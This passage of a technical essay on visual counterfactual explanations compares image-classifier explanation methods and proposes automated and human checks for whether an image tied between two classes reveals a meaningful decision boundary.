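ECED avoids the robust classifier but still relies on outside knowledge of the classes. It gives Stable Diffusion a text prompt naming the new class, so if that class is Persian cat, the generator would tend to draw one even without the classifier's gradient. The objection to DVCE therefore applies at least as strongly to ECED. One could measure the problem by running ECED with the prompt but without the gradient and counting how often the classifier's answer still changes.

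In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep ACE's filter and also penalise changes to the classifier's "spurious" internal features, which accompany the label without causing it. They train a VAE to separate these features from the ones that cause the label. They were responding to images in which ACE had aged women's faces by putting dark patches on their chins, apparently because beards go with age among men.

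In their comparison on larger face images, the new method changed the classifier's answer about smiling 97.9% of the time, compared with 77.5% for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported at least 95% for ACE on their face datasets, so the success rate evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

### Limiting where the image may change

An image that changes everywhere is hard to interpret, even if every change is visible. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul, another bird. The method altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which of these changes mattered.

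The RCSB method allows changes only inside a chosen region of the image. A model trained to fill in missing parts of photographs redraws the region while the classifier's gradient steers it toward the requested class. The user can paint the region by hand, have another model outline an object, or use the areas that a standard attribution method weights most heavily. The table shows how often, in percent, the classifier's answer changed to the requested class.

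| Method | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, better distance measure | 81.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| DVCE | 57.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| RCSB, most important 10% of the image | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RCSB, arbitrary shapes covering 10–20% | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| RCSB, arbitrary shapes covering 20–30% | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Sobieski and colleagues present the results for arbitrary shapes as a sign of versatility, but these results also weaken the explanations. If a patch placed without regard to the animal is nearly always enough to change the classifier's answer, then changing it through the bird's head shows only that this change was sufficient while everything else stayed fixed, not that the classifier normally relies on the head. In one of their examples, giving a cat a tiger's colouring on either its paws or its snout was enough to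 change the answer.

That is still a clearer statement than we could make from an unrestricted image. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed region hides interactions between objects, and that nobody can verify the classifier's reasoning without a ground truth. The realism scores also favour the method because most pixels in each image are unchanged from the original.

Restricting a change to one region doesn't by itself make the change meaningful. In the earlier illustration, changing every input by less than one grey level closed a gap of 10. If only 10% of the inputs may change, each has to change by about 8.5 levels, and if only 5% may change, by about 17. The result would be a grainy patch, perhaps visible but no more informative than the change to the whole image. RCSB relies on its image model to prevent this.

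### Limiting the directions of change

A region is a special case of a subspace, a limited set of directions in which the image may move. The directions could equally be coarse wave patterns, or a few edits that someone has chosen in advance. If *P* projects onto the allowed directions and the logit gap is linear with gradient *w*, the smallest move to a tie is

$$-\frac{g}{\|Pw\|^2}\,Pw, \qquad \text{with length } \frac{|g|}{\|Pw\|}.$$

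In the two-pixel example, the nearest tie was 2 away. If only the first pixel can vary, its value must change by −10/3, so the nearest tie is 3.33 away. A pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot change that much, so the restricted search correctly finds nothing.

Suppose a large image may change in only 1% of the possible directions, chosen without regard to the gradient. Typically a tenth of the gradient's length remains, so the nearest tie between the classes is ten times as far away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured distances in chosen directions with a version of DeepFool that finds such ties on the curved boundaries of real classifiers.

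The method needs no outside model, and the original classifier gives both classes equal probability on the resulting image. But the choice of subspace largely determines what that image looks like. A photo of a corgi might reach equal probabilities for "corgi" and "bread" through soft shading in one subspace and through specks in another, and neither image would be more correct. Even a subspace of coarse patterns allows shading too faint to notice.

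### Limiting changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, limit how much the network's internal responses may change. Russell had also helped to propose counterfactual explanations in the first place. The idea is that small changes can grow enormously as they pass through many layers, and that penalising the growth should stop the search from exploiting it. The method minimises

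$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|^2,$$

where *M* is the original class's score minus the highest other score, *T* is the requested value of *M*, and $C^{(l)}$ is the network's response at layer *l*.

The penalty moved more of the changes onto the object. In one test, the researchers drew a box around the most altered area and counted a miss if the box overlapped too little with the object. Misses fell from 46% to 43% with the penalty, and to 41% when they also multiplied the change by the gradient.

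The changes remained invisible, however, so Elliott and colleagues display them as heat maps. They conclude that preventing the growth isn't enough, because many tiny pixel changes can still add up. A heat map can show where the classifier is sensitive, but the altered image still shows no semantic change, so a tie found this way would still be degenerate, even though the pixel changes would be better placed.

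### Plausibility against faithfulness

An explanatory image should be plausible, meaning that it could be real, and faithful, meaning that it shows what changes the classifier's output. These goals conflict whenever the classifier relies on something implausible. For example, as Qiao and colleagues increased the strength of their penalty, fewer images changed the classifier's answer. They infer that many of the successes at low strength had depended on spurious features.

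That means the classifier was using those features. A dark patch on a woman's chin is of little use to someone who wants to know how a person could look older, but a developer auditing the classifier might want to see it, and the penalty removes it. The high cheekbones that ACE found are just as irrelevant to whether someone is smiling, yet they were one of the most useful discoveries in any of this work.

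Constraints that only forbid changes are easier to interpret than helpers that add content, such as a robust classifier, a text prompt or an image model. If restricting changes to a region or subspace rules out some ties, the remaining ones are still facts about the classifier, though perhaps unrepresentative ones. Helpers can add things to the picture that the explained classifier barely responds to. Suppose an altered image closes a gap of 10 between the two classes and shows one new stroke. If adding only that stroke to the original image lowers the gap to 9, most of the reduction depends on something else, and presenting the stroke as the explanation would be misleading.

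It therefore seems better to choose the constraint to suit the purpose of the explanation. For an audit, I expect a constraint that strictly limits which region may change, and uses as little outside knowledge about the classes as possible, to be more useful than one that produces the most attractive picture.

### Stopping at a tie

The most direct way to reach a tie is to set the step to 0.5 in Mirror-CFE. Its drawings miss the requested probabilities slightly, which can be corrected by classifying the drawing and adjusting the step by bisection. A search in a subspace can also end at an exact tie. Elliott and colleagues' method used *T* = −2, and setting *T* to zero instead makes the target a tie with the strongest rival class. The penalties would keep the result slightly on the original class's side of the boundary. A tie with a particular class requires replacing *M* with the logit gap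 between that class and the original.

The diffusion methods need a new objective, such as the square of the logit gap. This isn't enough for DVCE, which rescales the classifier's gradient to a fixed length at every step. The steps would not shrink near the tie, and the image would jump back and forth across the boundary. ACE's usual attack has the same problem because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Plain gradient descent worked as well for Jeanneret and colleagues but took twice as many steps.

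ACE also redraws part of the image at the end, which would almost certainly break an exact tie. An exact tie is easier to reach with RCSB, because it uses no new randomness after its first step. One could keep the initial noise fixed and bisect on the strength of the classifier's influence until the classifier gives the two classes equal probability on the finished image.

Stopping at a tie usually changes the image less than continuing past it. Mirror-CFE's images just past the boundary differed from the originals by an average of 0.12 per pixel on FashionMNIST, compared with 0.25 at the full mirror image. For blood cells, the differences were 0.05 and 0.14. A method that produces convincing images at high confidence may therefore still produce tied images with no meaningful change, and its published success rates are little help in judging whether it does. Showing the tied image between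 the original and a confident counterfactual from the same run helps viewers see whether the visible change begins before the tie or only after it.

| Constraint | Failure it reduces | Failure it leaves | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature projection with triangulation loss (Mirror-CFE) | Arbitrary direction of change; copies of the original with added noise | Adversarial images near the tie; details invented by the generator | Step size, loss settings, and the gap measured on the drawing |
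| Robust gradient in a cone (DVCE) | Invisible changes from an ordinary classifier | Features that only the helper uses | The helper, the cone angle, and the helper's own logit gap |
| Diffusion filter (ACE) | Fine adversarial noise | Changes that depend on the filter | Filter settings, and the gap with and without the filter |
| Heat-map region with a prompted generator (ECED) | Changes to the background | Class features supplied by the prompt | The prompt, the threshold, and a run without the classifier's gradient |
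| Penalty on spurious features | Irrelevant side effects | Hidden shortcuts that the classifier really uses | How the features were separated, and results without the penalty |
| Fixed region (RCSB) | Changes scattered over the whole image | Sufficient changes mistaken for the usual cause; hidden interactions | Who or what chose the region, and results for other regions |
| Subspace | Ties that need a precise pattern across all pixels | Faint changes within the subspace; appearance set by its choice | The allowed directions, and the distance to the unrestricted tie |
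| Limit on internal responses | Changes away from the object | Invisible changes | The layers and weights used, and the unmagnified image |

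## Testing a tied image without human judges

A tied image may show nothing about what separates the two classes, whatever constraint produced it. Seven checks can reveal this before anyone recruits viewers. Running them in the order below can save work, because the early ones take seconds and a failure there can make the rest unnecessary. Most of the calculations continue the example of the corgi photograph, in which changing every input by less than one grey level closed a gap of 10 between "corgi" and "bread".

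### Recompute the probabilities on the saved file

In the corgi photograph, each input had to move by about 0.85 of a grey level. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds this up to a full level, 1/255. The changes then lower the gap by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 11.8,$$

which takes it from 10 to about −1.8 instead of 0. With two classes, "bread" now has a probability of about 0.86, so the file is no longer a tie.

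Rounding can also erase a tie. If the original gap had been 5, each input would have needed to move by only 0.42 of a level, so every change would have rounded to zero and the saved file would have been identical to the original photograph.

Undoing about 15% of the one-level changes restores the tie in the corgi file. Changing a typical input by one level shifts the gap by only 0.00008, so the restored tie can be very close.

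To check the tie, one saves the image in a lossless format such as PNG, reloads it, and runs it through the classifier with the usual resizing and scaling. One then compares the gap between the tied classes with a tolerance chosen in advance and checks whether any third class has a higher probability.

Methods that search among a network's internal features need this check most, because the decoded image may lack the features the search found. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, a method that moves an image's features along one direction at a time and decodes the result. In a test with a fireboat classifier, moving along the direction for a water jet changed the predicted class 444 times in feature space, but only 109 of the decoded images changed the classifier's own prediction.

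### Disturb the image slightly

Almost any disturbance breaks an exact tie, so the useful measure is how much of the original change in the gap between the two class probabilities remains after the tied image is disturbed. Disturbing the starting image in the same way and comparing the gaps of the two disturbed images gives this measure.

Suppose a mild blur replaces each value in both the original corgi photograph and the tied image with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. If the tie was made by changing neighbouring values in unrelated directions, only about a ninth of the changes' combined effect remains, or 1.1 out of 10. If the blurred original still has a gap of 10, the blurred tie has a gap of 8.9, and the classifier again gives the corgi a probability close to 1. A faded stroke several pixels wide would keep most of its effect after the same blur.

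Random noise is a much weaker test, because its effects mostly cancel out. Even noise of ten grey levels per input would typically shift the corgi's gap by only 0.3, enough to change a probability of 0.5 to about 0.57. Blur and JPEG compression are more informative because they remove fine patterns.

A blur test can miss a tie made by faint, broad shading, because blurring barely changes such shading. It can also wrongly reject a meaningful change. A visible crumb texture may be a good reason for a classifier to move toward "bread", but blurring would destroy it. When an image fails, viewing the change both at its real strength and magnified can help before drawing a conclusion.

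### Continue past the tie

If the change moves the image toward the second class in a way people can recognise, a larger change should make that class easier to see. For a tie found by changing pixels, one can multiply the change by 1.5, 2 and 4. With a generator, one can request higher confidence in the second class while keeping the same starting noise. The resulting series resembles Booth and colleagues' confidence interpolation, except that every image comes from the same original.

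High confidence at the end of the strip doesn't show that the image has changed meaningfully. Doubling the corgi's change takes the gap to −10 and the probability of "bread" to 0.99995, but each input has moved by less than two grey levels, so people still see a corgi.

It also matters where on the strip the visible features appear. *CounterFlow*, which prints the images along the path from one class to another with the classifier's answers, shows that they can appear late. In most of the printed paths, for both digits and small photographs, the answer changed early, and the rest of the path made the picture a more convincing member of the new class. A tied image from such a path would lie near its beginning and might look much like the original, even though the path ends in a convincing 9.

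In that case, the later images show how the generator depicts the new class, but most of that class's features appear only after the classifier's prediction has changed, so the later images don't make the tied image a useful explanation.

For a face that already lies near the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* recommends a decisive change to the mouth rather than a faint change to a combination of unrelated pixels. A decisive change would usually move the image past the boundary, so the resulting image would not be tied.

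### Try a second classifier

If an image is ambiguous between a 3 and a 7, other good classifiers should also assign the two digits similar probabilities. A tie reached without meaningfully changing an image of a 3 often depends on details of one network. When it does, a separately trained network will still classify the image confidently as a 3.

I would measure how much of the second classifier's gap the change closes. Requiring a tie in both classifiers would be too strict, because they rarely put the boundary in exactly the same place. If the second classifier's gap for the corgi falls from 9 to 8.7, the change has closed 3% of it, and the tie is specific to the first classifier. A fall from 9 to 2 closes 78%, which suggests that both classifiers respond to something in the image.

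Published scores are based on class labels instead. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) call the second classifier an oracle and report how often it and the classifier being explained assign an altered image to the same class. They compared a plain gradient search based on Wachter and colleagues' proposal, a search guided by prototypes (typical examples of the target class), and a generative method. The table gives the agreement rates as percentages. Both MNIST columns use the same altered images, but each has its own oracle, trained on pixel values scaled to a different range.

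| Method | MNIST, first oracle | MNIST, second oracle | Faces (CelebA-HQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.8 |
| Search guided by prototypes | 37.7 | 38.5 | 32.8 |
| Generative method | 93.1 | 91.9 | 89.9 |

The generative method did best throughout, as hoped, but it explained a different kind of classifier from the other two methods. The results for the plain gradient search are worrying because its images had small, unrealistic-looking changes, yet the oracle agreed on 83% of the faces, not far below the 90% for the generative method. Replacing the oracle also changed the score from 73% to 48% for the same digit images. A result from a single second classifier may therefore depend as much on that classifier as on the image.

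Using several other classifiers as judges helps. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee of them in place of human experts and describes it as a cheap but imperfect substitute. The paper also counts how often the committee predicts the target class, regardless of what the explained classifier predicts. That count suits tied images because the explained classifier's label is arbitrary at an exact tie. But the committee's members were all trained on the same dataset, so they may have learned the same patterns that people can't see.

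*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* uses a distilled copy, a new network trained from different starting weights to imitate the explained classifier. The score is the share of changes in the classifier's answer that also occur in the copy's answer. One test used photographs of faces with a copyright tag that tended to accompany smiles. A diffusion method called DiME changed the classifier's answer for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those changes also occurred in the copy, compared with 91.0% without the tag.

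Testing a tied image on a distilled copy gives different information from testing it on an independent classifier. The copy is trained to reproduce the original's outputs, so if the original relies on the copyright tag, the copy probably will too. A change that works on the original but not on the copy therefore probably depends on a peculiarity of the original's weights. An independent classifier trained on photographs without the tag would ignore it. If that classifier disagreed with the original, this would show that the image isn't ambiguous in general, but the tag could still be the correct explanation of the original's output.

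The main problem with this kind of check is that all the networks can share the same weaknesses. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their second-model scores cannot detect a meaningless change if it works on every network, as some universal adversarial patterns do. They compared DiDAE with SCE, the method from the 2025 paper, on a classifier of blond hair. For SCE, 96.5% of the changed answers carried over to the second model, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE. But SCE often painted masks and textures onto the faces, and Bender and colleagues think these patterns caused its high score.

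They give more weight to Gain, a measure that doesn't depend on a second model's predictions for the altered images. They retrain the classifier on the altered images with corrected labels, then test it on real photographs. Gain is the percentage reduction in the classifier's errors. In one of their examples, accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. On blond hair, DiDAE's Gain was 35.5% and SCE's was 23.4%, although SCE ranked higher on the second-model score.

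Measuring gain requires many images and a teacher to label them, so we can use it to evaluate a method but not a single tied image. For a single image, the best protection against shared weaknesses is probably to choose second classifiers that differ in design and training images, including a robust one.

Second classifiers can also detect side effects. Hvilshøj and colleagues train one for each available label and measure how much its probabilities change. If a method adds makeup to a face, the probabilities from a lipstick classifier may reasonably change, but those from a smile classifier should not. They tried this on FakeMNIST, where a few pixels in the top-left corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant. The generative method left a digit classifier's probabilities unchanged. The other two methods shifted them, so those methods had altered parts of the image unrelated to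 the label.

### Run the generator without the classifier

To control for features that a generator adds by itself, researchers can repeat the run with the same starting image, random noise, region and text prompt, but with the classifier's gradient set to zero. The generator can make any change seen in this run without a signal from the classifier.

The gap should be measured on both the unguided image and the tied image. Suppose it is 10 for the corgi photograph, 7 after the generator has run alone, and 0 for the tied image. The generator has reduced the gap by 3 without guidance. If the fur already looks like crust in the unguided image, the crust is not evidence that the classifier's gradient caused it. Methods that start from random noise need this comparison for several noise samples.

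For an autoencoder, the control is to encode and decode the starting image without changing its latent code. Any blurring or lost detail in the copy comes from the autoencoder.

Some methods, such as *CounterFlow*, have no classifier gradient to switch off when they make an image. *CounterFlow* uses the classifier at that stage only to determine the original class. The classifier has its influence during training, when it sorts the training images into classes and contributes an extra loss that rewards a change in its answer. A generator-only control would require training a second version with the true labels and without that loss.

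I expect the two versions would often produce similar images. The digit classifier in that paper was 99.9% accurate, so sorting the training digits by its predictions probably gives almost the same groups as sorting them by their true labels. Much of each image may therefore show how 4s differ from 9s in the data, and would look the same for any accurate classifier.

An unguided run can understate how much the generator contributes. A diffusion model might change nothing without guidance, yet turn a slight push from the classifier into a complete snout. Running it again with a random push of the same strength would show how readily it adds features. Copying only the visible change onto the original image, as with the single stroke in the earlier example, also helps to separate the generator's influence from the classifier's.

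### Measure how close real examples lie

A tied image may lie in a region where the classifier had almost no training data. Data support measures this as the distance from the image to real examples. Pixel distance is misleading for a degenerate tie. The tied corgi is only about 1.3 units from a real photograph in Euclidean distance, while two unrelated photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 units apart, so the tied corgi looks extremely well supported.

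In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (June 2026), Gemou, Gamba and colleagues measure two distances in the internal features of a pretrained network with a linear classifier on top. The first is the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The second is the distance to the 20th nearest real example of the target class, which is short when examples of that class are common nearby.

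They then moved each image's features toward the target class within a fixed distance and number of steps. They counted a change in the prediction as a supported flip if it happened near real examples of the target class, and as an unsupported flip if such examples were scarce there. The remaining searches never changed the prediction. The two distances together predicted success better than the distance to the boundary alone, and far better than accuracy. Using the 5th, 10th or 50th nearest example instead of the 20th gave similar results.

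Gemou and colleagues compared two models on MNIST, one based on a ResNet-50 and the other on a vision transformer. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.01, but the share of images whose predicted class the search could change differed by 0.65. Some of the 0.65 difference may come from scale, because both searches had the same distance limit and distances in the two networks' features may not be comparable. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the transformer's features fixed and training the linear classifier several times from different starting weights. Accuracy varied by 0.01 and the share of changed predictions by 0.22.

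If a search finds no tied image nearby, or finds one very easily, the result may be an accident of training. Repeating the search on a retrained classifier would show how much the result depends on the training run.

Gemou and colleagues search only in feature space and produce no images. They note that a changed prediction there does not guarantee a meaningful picture. But one can compute the features of an existing tied image and use the same distances.

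Suppose a corgi photograph's 20th nearest corgi is 12 units away in feature space, and an invisible change moves the photograph's features by 5 units at right angles to the directions of those 20 neighbours. The 20th nearest corgi is now √(12² + 5²) = 13 units away, so the image is still among the corgis. If its 20th nearest loaf is 25 units away, while real loaves usually have 20 others within 12 units, the image has reached the boundary in a region with few real loaves.

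The distances are more reliable when measured in a second network's features, because a search that fools the first network may also have moved the image into a well-populated region of that network's features. Low support alone is a poor reason to reject an image, because digits halfway between a 3 and a 7 are rare in any collection.

### Plausibility scores

Several scores try to turn "looks realistic" into a number. Two common ones, IM1 and IM2, use autoencoders. An autoencoder trained only on 7s should reconstruct a 7 well and a 3 badly. If $x'$ is the altered image, $p$ the original class and $q$ the target class, IM1 is

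$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\|x' - AE_q(x')\|^2}{\|x' - AE_p(x')\|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $AE_q$ and $AE_p$ are autoencoders trained on one class each, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A low value means that the image resembles the target class more than the original one. IM2 compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on all classes:

$$\mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\|AE_q(x') - AE(x')\|^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \varepsilon}.$$

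Lower values are again supposed to be better.

For a tied image, IM1 is most useful when compared with its value for the starting image. Suppose the bread autoencoder reconstructs the original corgi with an error of 1,200 and the corgi autoencoder with an error of 400, so IM1 is 3. If the autoencoders fail to reproduce the invisible change, it adds less than 2 to either error. IM1 stays at about 3, correctly indicating that the picture has not moved toward bread. Ideally, a tied image would have an IM1 near 1, but such a value can also mean that the autoencoders do not distinguish the classes. On faces, Hvilshøj and colleagues got averages between 0.98 and 1.03 for all three of their methods, and the plain gradient search scored best.

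IM2 is less reliable. In one example, an almost black image got a better score than a recognisable 8, probably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. Both scores also depend on how pixel values are scaled, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, add a score that needs no second network. Moran's I, which comes from geography, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

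$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

$n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the value of pixel *i*, and $\bar{x}$ is the average value. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels *i* and *j* touch, including at corners, and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. Smooth areas give values near 1, random noise gives about 0, and alternating patterns give negative values. In one example, an image of a 7 had a Moran's I of 0.723. Altering it toward a 3 gave 0.728 with one method and 0.451 with another, because the second method left a checkerboard in the corner.

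Moran's I can detect a checkerboard but not a degenerate tie. If the brightness of the corgi photograph has a standard deviation of 0.25, scattered changes of 0.0033 lower its score by about 0.02%. It would be more informative to compute the score on the difference between the original photograph and the changed one. Scattered changes would then score about 0 and a new stroke would score high, but so would smooth shading too faint to see.

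Kareem and colleagues tested five methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with nine network architectures and every possible target class. The table gives their averages for MNIST, with standard deviations for IM1 in brackets. Success is the share of attempts that reached the target class.

| Method | Generative help | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) | Success |
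|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alibi-CF | None | 1.60 (2.71) | 0.111 | 0.68 | 61% |
| Min-Edit | GAN | 3.46 (10.35) | 0.108 | 0.70 | 62% |
| C-Min-Edit | GAN | 3.31 (9.82) | 0.109 | 0.69 | 69% |
| PIECE | GAN | 3.03 (10.57) | 0.088 | 0.70 | 27% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | Autoencoder | 1.08 (0.73) | 0.253 | 0.50 | 67% |

Alibi-CF, which uses no generative model, had a better average IM1 than all three methods that use a GAN. The spreads for the GAN methods are about three times their averages, so a few very large ratios probably account for much of the difference, and medians would be easier to interpret. Alibi-Proto-CF had the best IM1 but the worst IM2 and Moran's I. Its search minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which may be why it does well on IM1, a score based on reconstruction errors.

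The scores also ranked individual images differently. Kareem and colleagues compared IM1 with a third kind of score, the average similarity to real images of the target class, and found a rank correlation of 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10. The correlation between Moran's I and the similarity score was 0.26 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

The averages cover only successful images, and this set differed for each method. Success depended strongly on the target class. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A plausibility score averaged over one convenient pair of classes could therefore be misleading.

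Generated images may even get better realism scores than real ones when the score is based on a generator. *DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) measured realism by how closely a GAN could match each image, with a lower score supposed to mean a more realistic image. On average, real digits scored 15.44 and a VAE's copies of digits scored 14.64. One should at least compute any such score for real images of both classes and for the starting image before using it on a tied image.

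### One image through the whole list

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, someone starts with a handwritten 3 for which the classifier's "3" score is 10 higher than its "7" score. A diffusion model guided by the classifier produces a tied image in which the top of the 3 is flatter and the lower curve has faded.

| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Saved file | Gap of 0.03; all other classes below 0.01 | It is a tie within the chosen tolerance |
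| Blur | Gap of 9 for the blurred original, 1 for the blurred tie | The effect doesn't depend on fine noise |
| Past the tie | The lower curve fades further and a clear 7 appears | The visible change leads to the second class and begins before the tie |
| Three other classifiers | The change closes 64% to 75% of their gaps | The effect isn't specific to one network |
| Generator alone | The top flattens anyway; gap of 9 | The flat top comes mostly from the generator |
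| Data support | 20th nearest 3 at 9 units, 20th nearest 7 at 10; usually 6 for real digits | An unusual image, about equally close to both classes |
| Plausibility | IM1 falls from 2.5 to 1.1; Moran's I falls from 0.72 to 0.71 | No sign of artefacts |

Fading only the lower curve in the original image of the digit 3 (fifth row) would test whether that curve matters by itself. If this lowers the gap from 10 to 3, the curve accounts for most of the effect, and a caption should mention the curve and not the flat top.

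A workable rule is to reject a tied image as a boundary explanation if it has gained no visible feature of the second class, or if copying its visible change onto the original hardly moves the gap between the two classes. A report can still include the result as a finding about sensitivity, along with the outcome of the blur test.

If the change is visible and moves the gap but doesn't affect independent classifiers, the image may have exposed a shortcut such as the copyright tag. That result is worth reporting as a fact about this classifier, without calling the image ambiguous. Low data support or a poor plausibility score should prompt a closer look, but neither is reliable enough on its own to reject an image. The 3 in the table passes, so it is worth showing to people who don't know how it was made.

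## Testing whether people see the ambiguity

A tied image can pass every automated check and still look like an ordinary 3 to everyone who sees it. Booth and colleagues suspected that people could easily classify some of their tied images, but did not test this. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated 20,000 handwritten digits near the decision boundaries of five networks and asked people which digit they saw.

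### Steering toward a tie or a disagreement

Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on MNIST. After each denoising step, they changed the image slightly to lower a loss. For half of the images they used uncertainty guidance, which aims for equal probabilities from one classifier. For the digits 3 and 7, the loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_7.$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both target digits have a probability of 0.5. A clear 3 with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.31. An image with 0.2 for each target and 0.6 for another digit scores 1.61, so the loss also penalizes probability assigned to non-target digits.

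For the other half they used controversial guidance, which aims for opposite answers from two classifiers:

$$L = -\ln p^{(1)}_3 - \ln p^{(2)}_7.$$

Each classifier is confident about the resulting image, but the average of their probabilities is closer to a tie. If one gives "3" a probability of 0.95 and "7" 0.05, and the other does the reverse, the average for each digit is 0.5.

Wei and colleagues kept an uncertainty image only if its top two probabilities were both above 0.4, which means the two logits differed by less than about 0.41. They kept a controversial image only if each classifier gave its own target class a probability above 0.9. They also wanted the images to look like digits, so they used a network to help steer and filter them. The network was trained on data from a separate experiment, in which people answered "Is this image a digit?" for 20,000 generated images.

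Wei and colleagues use a diffusion model as a generative prior. They show example images made without it, which are covered in noise, and images from a VAE, which are blurry and vary little. They compare the examples by eye and report no human responses to them, so the comparison supports the claim that the prior makes digits more legible, but not that it makes them more ambiguous.

### What people answered

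Each participant saw one image at a time, with no time limit, and chose a digit from 0 to 9. Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people for 500 trials each, ten of which were attention checks. They excluded the 154 people who got fewer than seven checks right. The resulting dataset, which they call variMNIST, contains 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

They sorted the images by how people answered:

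| Outcome | Both target digits together | The less popular target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 80% of answers | at least 10% |
| Bias | at least 80% | below 10% |
| Failure | below 80% | any share |

Success and bias together came to nearly 80%. This total overstates success, because an image aimed at 3 and 7 counts as bias even if everybody calls it a 3. A degenerate tie would also count as bias. The pairs with the highest success rates were 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, each above 35%, while 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8 were below 3%. The overall success rate must be lower than the best pairs' rates, so bias probably makes up more than half of the 80%.

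Controversial guidance succeeded more often than uncertainty guidance, with a similar rate of bias. Among single classifiers, a small brain-inspired network called CORnet did best and logistic regression did worst. Among pairs, CORnet combined with VGG, a convolutional network, succeeded most often and had the least bias.

People also agreed with some classifiers more than others on the controversial images. They chose the digit that CORnet or VGG was steered toward nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer or a simple fully connected network and 20% for logistic regression. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because VGG and the fully connected network both classified about 98% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet people agreed with VGG about twice as often. Many of the controversial images were probably clear to people and misclassified by one of the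 two classifiers.

### One dissenting answer can be enough

The 10% threshold is too low when each image got only about six answers. If five people answer "3" and one answers "7", the less popular target has 17% of the answers and the image counts as a success. Wei and colleagues describe success as a balanced choice between the two targets, but with one answer in six, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.4% to 64%.

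The dissenting answer may also be a mistake. Suppose 3% of answers to a perfectly clear 3 are slips to "7". The chance of at least one slip in six answers is

$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17,$$

so about 17% of clear images would count as successes. With 40 answers per image, the same rule and the same slips would pass only about 3%.

Slips were probably rarer than that for most pairs. The 7 and 8 keys are next to each other, and that pair succeeded less than 3% of the time. Unless most of those images looked like neither digit, slips between the two must have been below about 0.5%. Slips could be more common for pairs that people confuse easily, such as 1 and 7, which was one of the most successful pairs. People also answered more slowly on images they disagreed about (a rank correlation of 0.55), which suggests real hesitation on many of them.

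So variMNIST very likely contains many ambiguous digits, but its success rate is a poor estimate of how many. Wei and colleagues published the data, so anyone can apply a stricter rule. The answers to the attention checks would give a direct estimate of how often people made mistakes.

A similar problem affected an earlier debate about whether people can guess how networks label adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that around 90% of participants agreed with the network in a task with 48 images and 48 possible labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that participants needed only two matches out of 48 to count as agreeing. On average, participants matched the network on 10% of the images, well above the 2% expected by chance, but none matched it on half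 or more.

### Network uncertainty and human disagreement

Wei and colleagues also compared the entropy of each network's probabilities with the entropy of people's answers, which is zero when everyone agrees. For VGG, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08, so the network's uncertainty about an image was almost no help in predicting how much people disagreed about it.

They then trained VGG further on a mixture of ordinary digits and variMNIST images labelled with people's answers. On held-out images, the correlation rose to 0.74. The images had contained the information needed to predict human disagreement, but the original network's probabilities did not reflect it.

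The correlation of 0.08 is for images generated near decision boundaries and then filtered by their probabilities. It might well be higher for ordinary digits. But searching for images with equal class probabilities produces the kind of image for which the correlation was low, so finding one this way is poor evidence that people would hesitate over it.

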